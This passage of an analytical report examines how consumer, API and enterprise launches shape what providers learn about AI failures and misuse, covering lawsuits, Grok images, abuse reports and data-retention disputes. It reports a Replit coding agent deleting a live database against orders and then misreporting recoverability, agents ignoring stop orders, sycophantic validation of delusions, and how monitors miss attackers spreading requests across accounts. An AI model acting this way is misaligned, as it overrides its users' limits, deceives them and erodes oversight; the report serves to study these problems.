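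Even these delays understate how long the alleged failures went unnoticed, because they are counted from the death or injury. Raine first wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in late 2024, at least eight months before the lawsuit. Habib's family lives in Lebanon, where police examined his devices, and the family went three months without information, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

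In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped 12 suits under one judge, and by December there were 33. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 update on its mental-health work that it expected more. The number of suits can rise without the failure becoming more common. News of the first suits led other families to look at old chats and find lawyers, and the firms involved were already investigating dozens of potential claims in late 2025.

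Lawsuits also overrepresent severe harm. Five of the first eight cases concerned deaths. A lawsuit requires a serious injury, access to the conversations and a lawyer willing to take the case, so a person who spent a miserable year depending on a chatbot and then recovered will rarely appear in one. All eight cases blame GPT-4o and the same design features, but this similarity is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases had been prepared independently. The same two organizations filed seven of them, and one, the Tech Justice Law Project, helped prepare and file the eighth. The organizations may have chosen clients whose stories fitted an argument they had already made against another chatbot company, Character.AI.

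Some alleged victims never used the chatbot, so they could not read its responses or report them through the app. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

Families of people killed or wounded in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026 have also sued. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to report it to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Later suits claim that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, but the company disputes this description of its decisions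 (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). A consumer app can give a provider excellent records without giving anyone else a say in how it uses them. If the families are right, OpenAI recorded the danger and its staff recognized it, but the company did not report it.

### Grok's images, which anyone could count

Outsiders can measure failures in a consumer launch within days if the product publishes its output. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, and users can send it requests in public replies. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to edit photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in the same threads, where the people in the pictures could find them.

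The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period, used an AI tool to find the sexualized ones, and applied their share, about 65%, to the total. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, looked at 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and about 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

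Because the random sample was so large, the main estimate has a sampling error of only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Definitions affect the estimates more than sampling error does. The two groups studied different days and used different categories, which may explain the gap between 53% and 65%. The estimate of 3 million also does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok invented, so it is not a count of victims.

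Still, the public posts on X showed both the number of failures and the total number of images, which is enough to estimate a rate. A skeptic could draw another sample and apply a stricter definition. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such an estimate for ChatGPT's flattery, because users posted screenshots of it but not the millions of unremarkable replies.

Because the images were posted publicly, people other than the requester could also see them. Women found altered pictures of themselves under their own posts, and journalists could read the requests. In January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers and then restricted the editing of pictures of real people. None of this applies to images that people made in Grok's separate app and kept to themselves. The counts therefore cover only public images, and the number of private ones could be smaller or larger.

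### What a consumer launch hides

Harm that develops slowly is hard to detect because the people it affects are often the least able to report it. A user who comes to believe a delusion thinks the chatbot is right. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed suits for two people who say that months of conversations with ChatGPT led them into psychosis. Both were recovering when the suits were filed. Someone who had not recovered would have had no reason to complain, and a user who stopped using the app would look like any other lost customer in the provider's data.

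Bad advice can go unreported just as easily. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). These accounts are allegations, but they illustrate why users seldom complain about such failures at the time. Reassuring advice is pleasant to receive, and the recipient usually doesn't know enough to see that it is wrong. By the time the harm appears, a doctor or relative may not know that a chatbot was involved.

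A provider can also overlook a whole kind of use. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI admitted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI had the conversations on its servers but no test for the problem, and with hundreds of millions of users, no one will come across it by reading chats at random.

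A large user base also makes skilled misuse harder to find. Suppose that one in a million of 800 million weekly users is a capable criminal, and that an automated filter flags all 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. Reviewers would face about 800,800 flagged accounts and would have to check about 1,000 for each criminal they found. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the filter's accuracy because capable criminals try to look ordinary. Other users quickly find embarrassing replies, but they don't expose this kind of misuse, because the person who gets the dangerous answer wanted it and keeps it secret.

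Finally, people using a chat app rarely see how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. Most of the chats in Potts and Sudhof's study ended after one answer. Consumers now have access to agents, but few give them tasks that run for thousands of steps. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, a ten-step task will go wrong about once in 1,000 attempts and a 2,000-step task almost once in five. Enough short tasks would eventually reveal that mistake, but not a failure that begins only after hundreds of steps, such as an agent losing track of an instruction it received at the start. A software company that leaves an agent running on its code overnight is much more likely to encounter such a failure.

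## API-first launches and company abuse reports

Companies that leave a model working on their code overnight often reach it through an API, as do the many apps that offer another company's model under their own name. An API launch therefore exposes a model to uses its provider did not design, but it also puts a business between the provider and the people who receive the answers.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

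The best-documented API-first launch is that of GPT-3, whose private beta began in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the controls OpenAI used besides approving customers and reviewing their applications. Quotas capped the total amount of text a customer could process, and rate limits capped how fast a customer could send requests. OpenAI piloted riskier uses, such as generating long texts, with a few customers first. It ended the API's waiting list only after it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

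OpenAI learned from the reviews what each product was for, which should have made uses outside that purpose easier to notice. But the controls also limited the number of interactions and favored customers with a respectable plan. The beta was therefore poorly suited to discovering rare failures, or the odd things people do with a chatbot when they don't have to submit a plan first.

OpenAI had expected influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, and it built its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it foresaw, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from its coding model Codex. By March 2022, it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI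 had not foreseen some of this misuse, and it had underestimated how common other kinds would be.

Medical spam probably was common, because OpenAI's detection system was designed to catch propaganda and should, if anything, have exaggerated propaganda's share of the total. Influence operations weren't necessarily rare, since a careful propagandist might need only a few paragraphs a week, while a spammer sends large volumes of similar text. OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases by type or say how many customers they came from. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. Its public threat reporting began in February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), and has consisted mainly of case studies.

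OpenAI's staff learned of some misuse but didn't address it for a while because the company had no clear policy on it. Published safety tests were of limited help. Some covered only a narrow topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, which don't show what a model writes when its answers are unrestricted. OpenAI eventually built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm.

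As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. It guessed that propaganda would take the form of long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. A pilot study of longer texts then found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. A small pilot is weak evidence for this, since a few customers who know that OpenAI is watching will seldom break the rules whatever the limit is.

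Later cases support both views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that mostly produced short comments and images, which hardly anyone engaged with. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The same operation's short comments attracted little attention. OpenAI's original worry about long articles was therefore reasonable, although capping their length was a poor solution.

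In June 2022, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which also sold access to language models, joined OpenAI in recommending similar controls to all providers. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) lists rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before they go live, and monitoring for unusual activity. Most of these controls apply to operators and reach end users only indirectly. The three companies also urged providers to publish what they learned about misuse.

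### What the provider loses behind an operator

Suppose an insurance company puts a model in its app. A customer asks whether her policy covers a burst pipe, and the model wrongly answers that it does. The table shows how her question reaches the provider's log.

| Step | What happens | What the provider loses |
|---|---|---|
| End user | She asks about the pipe and learns weeks later that the insurer won't pay | Her identity, her circumstances and the outcome |
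| Operator's app | The app looks up her policy, shortens the conversation and picks a model | Whatever the app leaves out, such as earlier messages or another model's answers |
| System prompt | The insurer's standing instructions tell the model to be brief and reassuring | The reasons for the instructions, and any way to check the facts in them |
| API request | The text arrives under the insurer's account | The link between this request and her other requests |
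| Provider's log | The provider keeps the text for up to 30 days by default, or not at all under zero data retention | The record itself, probably before anyone complains |

An employee of the provider who read this log would see a polite, fluent answer to an ordinary question. Even if they suspected a mistake, they might not be able to tell whether the model misread the policy or the app sent it the wrong one. The insurer can find out, and the customer's complaint will go to the insurer, which has no obvious reason to pass the complaint on to the provider.

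OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to give users an easy way to report problems and to have a person monitor the reports. It also invites developers to send safety issues to OpenAI through its vulnerability disclosure program. Both depend on operators being willing to act. In early 2024, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, criticized providers for giving their own chatbots some protections while requiring almost none of the companies that used their APIs. Its report, *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, called on providers to let both end users and operators report problems to them. OpenAI has since added automatic checks on API requests, but these look for dangerous requests and would not catch a wrong answer about a burst pipe.

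Safety identifiers restore part of what the provider loses. An operator converts a customer's username or email address into a scrambled string (a hash) and sends it with each of that customer's requests. OpenAI can then tell which requests came from the same person without learning who it is. Suppose someone makes 40 suspicious requests in a month, in an app that sends 2 million. Each request might be innocent on its own, but the shared identifier lets OpenAI link all 40 to one person.

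Identifiers also let OpenAI block a single user instead of a whole organization. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an operator's traffic repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI sends a warning, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organization's access to the model. Operators with many unknown users therefore have a good reason to send identifiers.

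But identifiers are optional, and the operators who care least about misuse are probably the least likely to include them. Identifiers don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's APIs, and a blocked user who opens a new account with the operator will get a new identifier. The provider also can't learn from an identifier what happened after the answer. In the insurance example, it would help only if the customer came back to the chat to complain, because the provider could then connect the complaint with the earlier answer.

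Sometimes the provider can't be sure which customer it is dealing with. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups that stole API keys from Anthropic's customers. These keys are the passwords that identify a paying customer's software. One politically motivated hacker ran a campaign against European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. This activity initially looked to Anthropic like the customers' own. A safety identifier is little help here because a thief with the key doesn't need to go through the operator's app.

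### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin posted the story on X with screenshots, and within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

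Replit was the operator and Lemkin the end user. The public learned of the failure because Lemkin chose to write about it. Lemkin had been posting about the project for days, had a large audience, and had no employer to embarrass. Recognizing the failure took no expertise, because the data was gone. A bank's staff would have noticed just as quickly, but would probably have told only Replit.

The company that trained the underlying model was in a worse position to notice. Deleting a database is routine in software development, and it was a disaster here because the database was live and the user had forbidden changes. The log might have contained Lemkin's instruction, but someone would have had to look for it. News coverage also focused on Replit, which was partly fair because Replit had given the agent access to live data, and Masad's remedy changed the product rather than the model. Readers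 would have learned little from the episode about whether the same model made similar mistakes in other companies' products.

### How providers find and count misuse

An abuse report is a provider's published account of misuse it found on its own service. Lemkin broke no rules, so the deletion would not have appeared in one. These reports are still among the richest public evidence about how people use models in private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published several in 2026, but the three companies count different things.

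*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's September report instead describes selected operations. Google's evidence is broader because it owns Mandiant, a firm that businesses call in after an attack. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combined Mandiant's investigations with activity on Google's model Gemini and the group's own research.

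| Report | Evidence | What it counts | Product or channel named | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Prompts, work reports that users uploaded, and matching posts on X | Two "clusters" of accounts | ChatGPT | The number of accounts |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Automated safeguards and staff investigations | 832 accounts | Chat, API and the coding tool Claude Code | The actors' identities, and banned accounts with too little detail |
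| Anthropic, September 2026 | Staff investigations, open sources and outside tips | Operations | Model families, and sometimes Claude Code or API keys | Most victims' names |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Hacked companies' systems, Gemini activity and outside research | Hacking groups and malware | Usually just Gemini, with the API named for some malware | The name of a program with an unusual security hole |

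Counts of networks and counts of accounts can't be added together or compared, because a network can have any number of accounts. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in 20 months, while Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts from a single year. A large operation can also be counted as a single account. Anthropic removed one account whose owner had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. More than 300 accounts on X backed the operation.

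The number of cases in a report is partly an editorial choice. OpenAI covered two clusters in June, one in August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and two operations in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The drop from June to August does not show that misuse halved. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical.

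OpenAI's reports mostly concern ChatGPT accounts, but *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that involved several ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. An automated chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, while staff used ChatGPT to translate messages, analyze accounts and write daily reports on how much money they could take from each victim.

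The reports and tax questions made the fraud unmistakable. The receptionist alone would have been much harder to judge, because honest companies also run flirtatious chatbots. This difference in evidence may help explain why OpenAI's reports mostly describe ChatGPT accounts. A person who uses a chat app for a whole job leaves drafts, plans and complaints in one account, whereas an API customer may send only the finished product's traffic.

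Investigators sometimes find API misuse on the victim's device. Google's May report covers Android malware, first identified by the security company ESET, that uses the Gemini API to choose its next action. Software that depends on an API has to contain instructions for reaching it, so a researcher who obtains the program can see which model it uses without access to the provider's logs. When a person reads a chatbot's advice and then types a command, the command doesn't show which model they used.

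Google also found an attack tool that exploited a previously unknown security hole. It believes criminals developed the tool with AI, though probably not with Gemini. Finding this required evidence from outside Google's own service. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to carry out much of the work with little human direction. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors in their data. It differed from them in how the model linked the steps of an attack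 together. An investigator can see that only by following a long series of requests, which supports Anthropic's argument for keeping records of its most capable models' traffic.

### Do the cases show which channel attracts misuse?

Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 actors had misused Claude Code. Hackers may well prefer the coding tool to the chat app, since 560 of the 832 used the model to develop malware, and a coding tool is the obvious place to write software. But the 80% also depends on which accounts Anthropic detected and which of those had enough detail for the study.

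For example, suppose that 1,000 attackers use Claude Code and another 1,000 use the chat app. Attackers who use a coding tool leave long records of commands and files, so suppose that 40% of them end up in the study, compared with 10% of those who only chat. The study would then contain 400 attackers from Claude Code and 100 from the chat app, so Claude Code's share would be 80% even though equal numbers of attackers used each product.

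Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many people use each product. If Claude Code had a tenth as many users as the chat app, equal numbers of attackers would mean that its users were ten times as likely to be attackers. The invented figures can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what else one assumes. Even an accurate count of attackers using Claude Code would not show which channel they came through, because people can use the product with a personal subscription, through an API account or under a company contract.

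The same study has some evidence against a simple link between channel and danger. Actors who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. The high-risk actors differed in what they asked for. For example, those who used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But the comparison covers only people whom Anthropic had already caught and could describe in detail, so it would exclude any skilled attackers who use the API and leave few traces.

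Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe that attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Some offenders are also easier to detect than others. The scammers who told ChatGPT their occupation were easy to identify, and more discreet ones are presumably still operating. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence abroad. The operation had been using Claude every day to produce material for a radio station. Since Anthropic learned of even this daily use from an outsider, other operations that no outsider is investigating may still be running.

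The absence of cases should be read with the same caution. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic points to the safeguards on those models, and they may well be part of the reason. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, when Mythos was available only to selected organizations, so few people could have misused it.

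Abuse reports are also better evidence of attempted misuse than of harm. Anthropic can watch an influence operation while its organizers plan it and write the material, but cannot see it once it goes live and then relies on public sources, as OpenAI does. In the romance scam, OpenAI estimated that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but the main evidence was what the scammers had typed, and they may have exaggerated to impress their bosses. Most of the influence operations the two companies found had small audiences. Anthropic stopped several early, so it is hard to know whether they would have failed anyway. Successful operations may also be better at avoiding detection.

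A single well-documented case is still enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens, even without knowing how often. Before November 2025, one could doubt that a spy agency would let a commercial model run much of an intrusion, and the espionage case showed that one had. The GPT-3 record was valuable in the same way, because OpenAI found some misuse it had not thought of.

### Why providers withhold details

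Some omissions protect other people. Google did not name the program with the unknown security hole, and worked with its maker to fix the problem. Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so that readers could not identify the actors. Anthropic refers to victims as "an airline" or "an energy company," and OpenAI did not name the publications that printed the Iranian operation's articles. A company that expected such a report to name it might be slower to ask for help.

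Providers also have to consider what attackers might learn from their reports. Anthropic writes that sophisticated groups continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them, so a full account of what triggered a ban would help the next group. It shares some technical evidence with governments and other companies instead. Its September report does list network addresses and web domains that attackers used, so other organizations can search their own records for the same intruders. Outsiders can check that part of a report without seeing anyone's chats.

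These reasons are much less persuasive for totals. A provider could publish how many accounts it banned for each kind of misuse in each product, along with the number of active accounts, without naming a victim or explaining how it caught anyone. This would give competitors information about the size of its products, and critics might mistake a high number for a sign of danger when it reflected diligent enforcement. Outsiders would still have to guess how much misuse the provider had missed, but they could calculate how often it bans accounts in each channel.

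## Enterprise-first launches and data retention

Even a provider willing to publish totals for every channel would struggle to produce them for business customers, because it has often promised not to keep what they send, or not to read it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI argued publicly about such promises. Both had concluded that they could not detect some serious misuse of their newest models without reviewing past requests.

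### What business use exposes

Businesses connect models to things people chatting at home seldom have, such as contracts, customer records and passwords to live systems. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that the British arm of the logistics company TVS built for its staff. The assistant searches the company's internal documents, project records and code, and passes the most relevant pieces to a language model, which writes the answer.

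An assistant like this might retrieve last year's contract and present the old prices as current. The employee who asked is poorly placed to catch the mistake, because she doesn't know the current prices. Such errors can end up in invoices, legal briefs and engineering plans. The assistant could also leak data, for example by showing a salary list to the wrong employee if someone set the permissions carelessly. It may also read material from outsiders, such as incoming email, which a hostile sender can write to mislead it.

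Agents can do damage directly. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions agents that exploit software flaws to get into databases without authorization. An agent on a company's network can damage many more systems than one on a home computer.

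Business accounts are also worth stealing, as with the API keys that hackers took from Anthropic's customers.

### Who notices a failure, and who hears of it

Some of the most detailed numbers on how such failures are discovered come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cited, drew on hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft logged for generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%.

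The gap partly reflects how new the services were. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software. A conventional monitor measures things like response times and error codes, so it can detect that a server has stopped answering but not that an answer is wrong. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, 14.5% were "invalid inference", which includes poor or inappropriate output, and it was often users who reported these. The monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI than for other services (11.0% against 3.8%), and generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve.

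The 38.3% is better evidence about outages than about misbehavior, since most of the severe incidents were performance problems or failed deployments. It also covers only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed. Wrong answers that passed the monitor and convinced the user never entered Microsoft's database, and including them would have lowered the share caught by monitors.

The paper reports percentages and normalized units because company policy did not allow publishing the exact number of incidents. So even when a company lets researchers publish a study of its failures, outsiders may not have the data to calculate a rate.

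Most businesses have less reason than Microsoft to publish anything, and an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement by posting a screenshot could lose their job. A customer's complaint normally goes into a support ticket that only the customer and its supplier can read. The supplier fixes the problem, and neither side gains by telling anyone else. If a bank announced that its assistant had misquoted loan terms, clients and regulators would ask questions, and a rival that had the same fault but said nothing would look safer.

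A customer may keep good records, but for a different purpose. TVS saves its employees' questions and the assistant's answers. Its monitoring system counts messages and users, measures response times, and breaks down use by department and job title. These figures measure whether employees use the assistant, but not whether its answers are right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe interviews with staff and suggest a channel for reporting quality and safety incidents, but those reports would also stay inside the company.

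### What zero data retention discards

For a customer with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI leaves the text of prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs, and its API overrides any setting in the customer's code that would store a response.

"Zero" is an exaggeration, though, because the terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic contain exceptions.

| What can remain | Terms |
|---|---|
| Images that may show child sexual abuse | OpenAI keeps them for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material |
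| Encrypted data from prompt caching, which avoids repeating the same computation | OpenAI keeps it for up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files, batches of requests and hosted agent sessions | Both companies exclude these features from ZDR, and OpenAI stores the data until the customer deletes it |
| Results from safety classifiers, such as a label marking a request as harmful | Anthropic keeps them to enforce its usage policy |
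| Data that the model sends to another company's tool | The other company's policy applies |

Hosted agent sessions are an exception because the service has to store what the agent has done so far. Some long-running work therefore leaves a record even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), unless they run the agent on their own machines.

OpenAI can also suspend zero data retention for a particular customer's use of a model, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag. Anthropic makes a similar exception for combating misuse.

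### Why a monitor needs past requests

Under ZDR, automated filters still check each request as the model processes it. They work well when a single request is plainly dangerous. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a case where they would fail, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access and which security tools could detect it. Each question could come from someone defending the company, but together they suggest a planned break-in.

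A simplified calculation shows how much a monitor loses by judging each request alone. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. By Bayes' rule, each such request triples the odds that its sender is an attacker, provided the requests are independent.

| Suspicious requests considered together | Probability that the user is an attacker |
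|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 84% |

A monitor that discards each request before receiving the next never assigns a user more than a 0.003% probability of being an attacker, however many requests arrive. If it flagged users at that probability, it would flag about 33,000 honest people for every attacker. Even a monitor that keeps each account's history can miss an attacker who spreads the 12 requests evenly over four accounts. Unless it could link the accounts, it would treat them as four users, each with about a 0.03% probability of being an attacker.

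These numbers are invented, and assuming independence makes the monitor look better than it would be. A tester hired to attack a company's own systems will send a dozen such requests for honest reasons. Suspicion should therefore grow more slowly than the table shows, and someone may have to find out what the person was doing before the provider closes the account.

Stolen credentials raise the same problem. A thief's requests may each look ordinary, but together they depart from the customer's usual pattern, which a monitor can detect only if it has a record of that pattern. Agents can also carry an attack across sessions. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

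A monitor could in principle keep a running score for each user and discard the text, but then nobody could revise the score in light of later events. A question about a firewall may look innocent until a request three weeks later names the company that owns it, and by then the monitor has discarded the question's wording. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia pointed out that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains something. The companies disagreed about what to retain and who should hold it.

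### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on June 9, the day it launched Fable 5, and applied on its own platform and on its partners' clouds. The rule changed nothing for chat app users or for businesses without zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored their text. Customers with ZDR had to turn on retention for each workspace where they wanted to use the new models, but could leave it off elsewhere, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains.

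By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

Within two days, Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of the model (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*), although it helps sell Fable 5 through its own cloud service. The block covered internal use of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot (Kanchwala, 2026, *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Employees could still use other Claude models with ZDR. Kanchwala also noted that Anthropic could keep flagged inputs for up to two years, so the conversations most likely to be sensitive could be kept far longer than 30 days.

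Other companies objected to Anthropic directly. Many in regulated industries said they would have to update their contracts and notify all their customers that another firm now held their data. Some handle privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see these. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the retention rule essential, but predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it.

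OpenAI took a different approach on August 19, when it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests without letting the company's staff see the text. The Next Web cited a Bloomberg report that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, and said the *Wall Street Journal* described the preview as a bid for Anthropic customers unhappy with the retention rule.

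Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. EFS, which the company developed with more than 100 customers, stores the text in the customer's own cloud account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic had worked for months with eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could look at the text. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR).

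According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, data retention for at least 30 days is still the default for all the Mythos and Fable models, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The temporary zero data retention (ZDR) option covers only the Fable models and only eligible customers, and Anthropic may withdraw it. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

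OpenAI began rolling out its system on September 22, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system as an option for approved customers. Anthropic's EFS reached customers two months later. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. EFS is in public beta on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

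### Who holds the record and who sees the flag

OpenAI's system creates a record when a safety classifier refers an interaction for further checking or a sampling rule selects it. According to Convective, the software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry pointing to the record but no copy of it, and if the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone. A customer with "zero" retention may therefore hold a month of selected conversations it would not otherwise have kept.

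EFS analyzes a rolling window of traffic for problems such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can then investigate using the text in its own storage. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud get safeguards that the cloud company operates, and the data never leaves that company's environment.

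| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer |
| Who sees a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its category and severity |
| Who may read the text behind the flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
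| What reaches the public | What Anthropic chooses to publish | What the customer chooses to disclose | What the customer discloses, and any totals OpenAI publishes |

Sending the flag to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's key, the bank's staff can easily check whether an employee sent the requests. Sending it to the customer works badly when the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because the warning goes to the culprits. Anthropic would have to catch such a customer with the real-time classifiers and enforcement systems it still runs on all traffic. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can act against the account without the customer's cooperation.

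The new designs may do more to hide misbehavior by the model itself. Suppose that at six banks, an agent ignores an order to stop. Each bank might receive a flag, treat it as an isolated fault and close the case. Only the provider can retrain the model, but it would need to know about the six similar cases. OpenAI could see six alerts in one category, though without the text it might not recognize a common cause. Anthropic would depend more on what the banks chose to report.

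Abuse reports will probably get worse too. The best ones describe what an attacker typed and how the attack progressed, because the provider's investigators could read the text. If the text stays with the customer, a case from inside a large company will appear in such a report only if that company agrees to share it. No version of these systems is designed to find ordinary mistakes, either. If a model invents a clause in a contract, the error isn't flagged because it doesn't resemble an attack.

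### Privacy and safety

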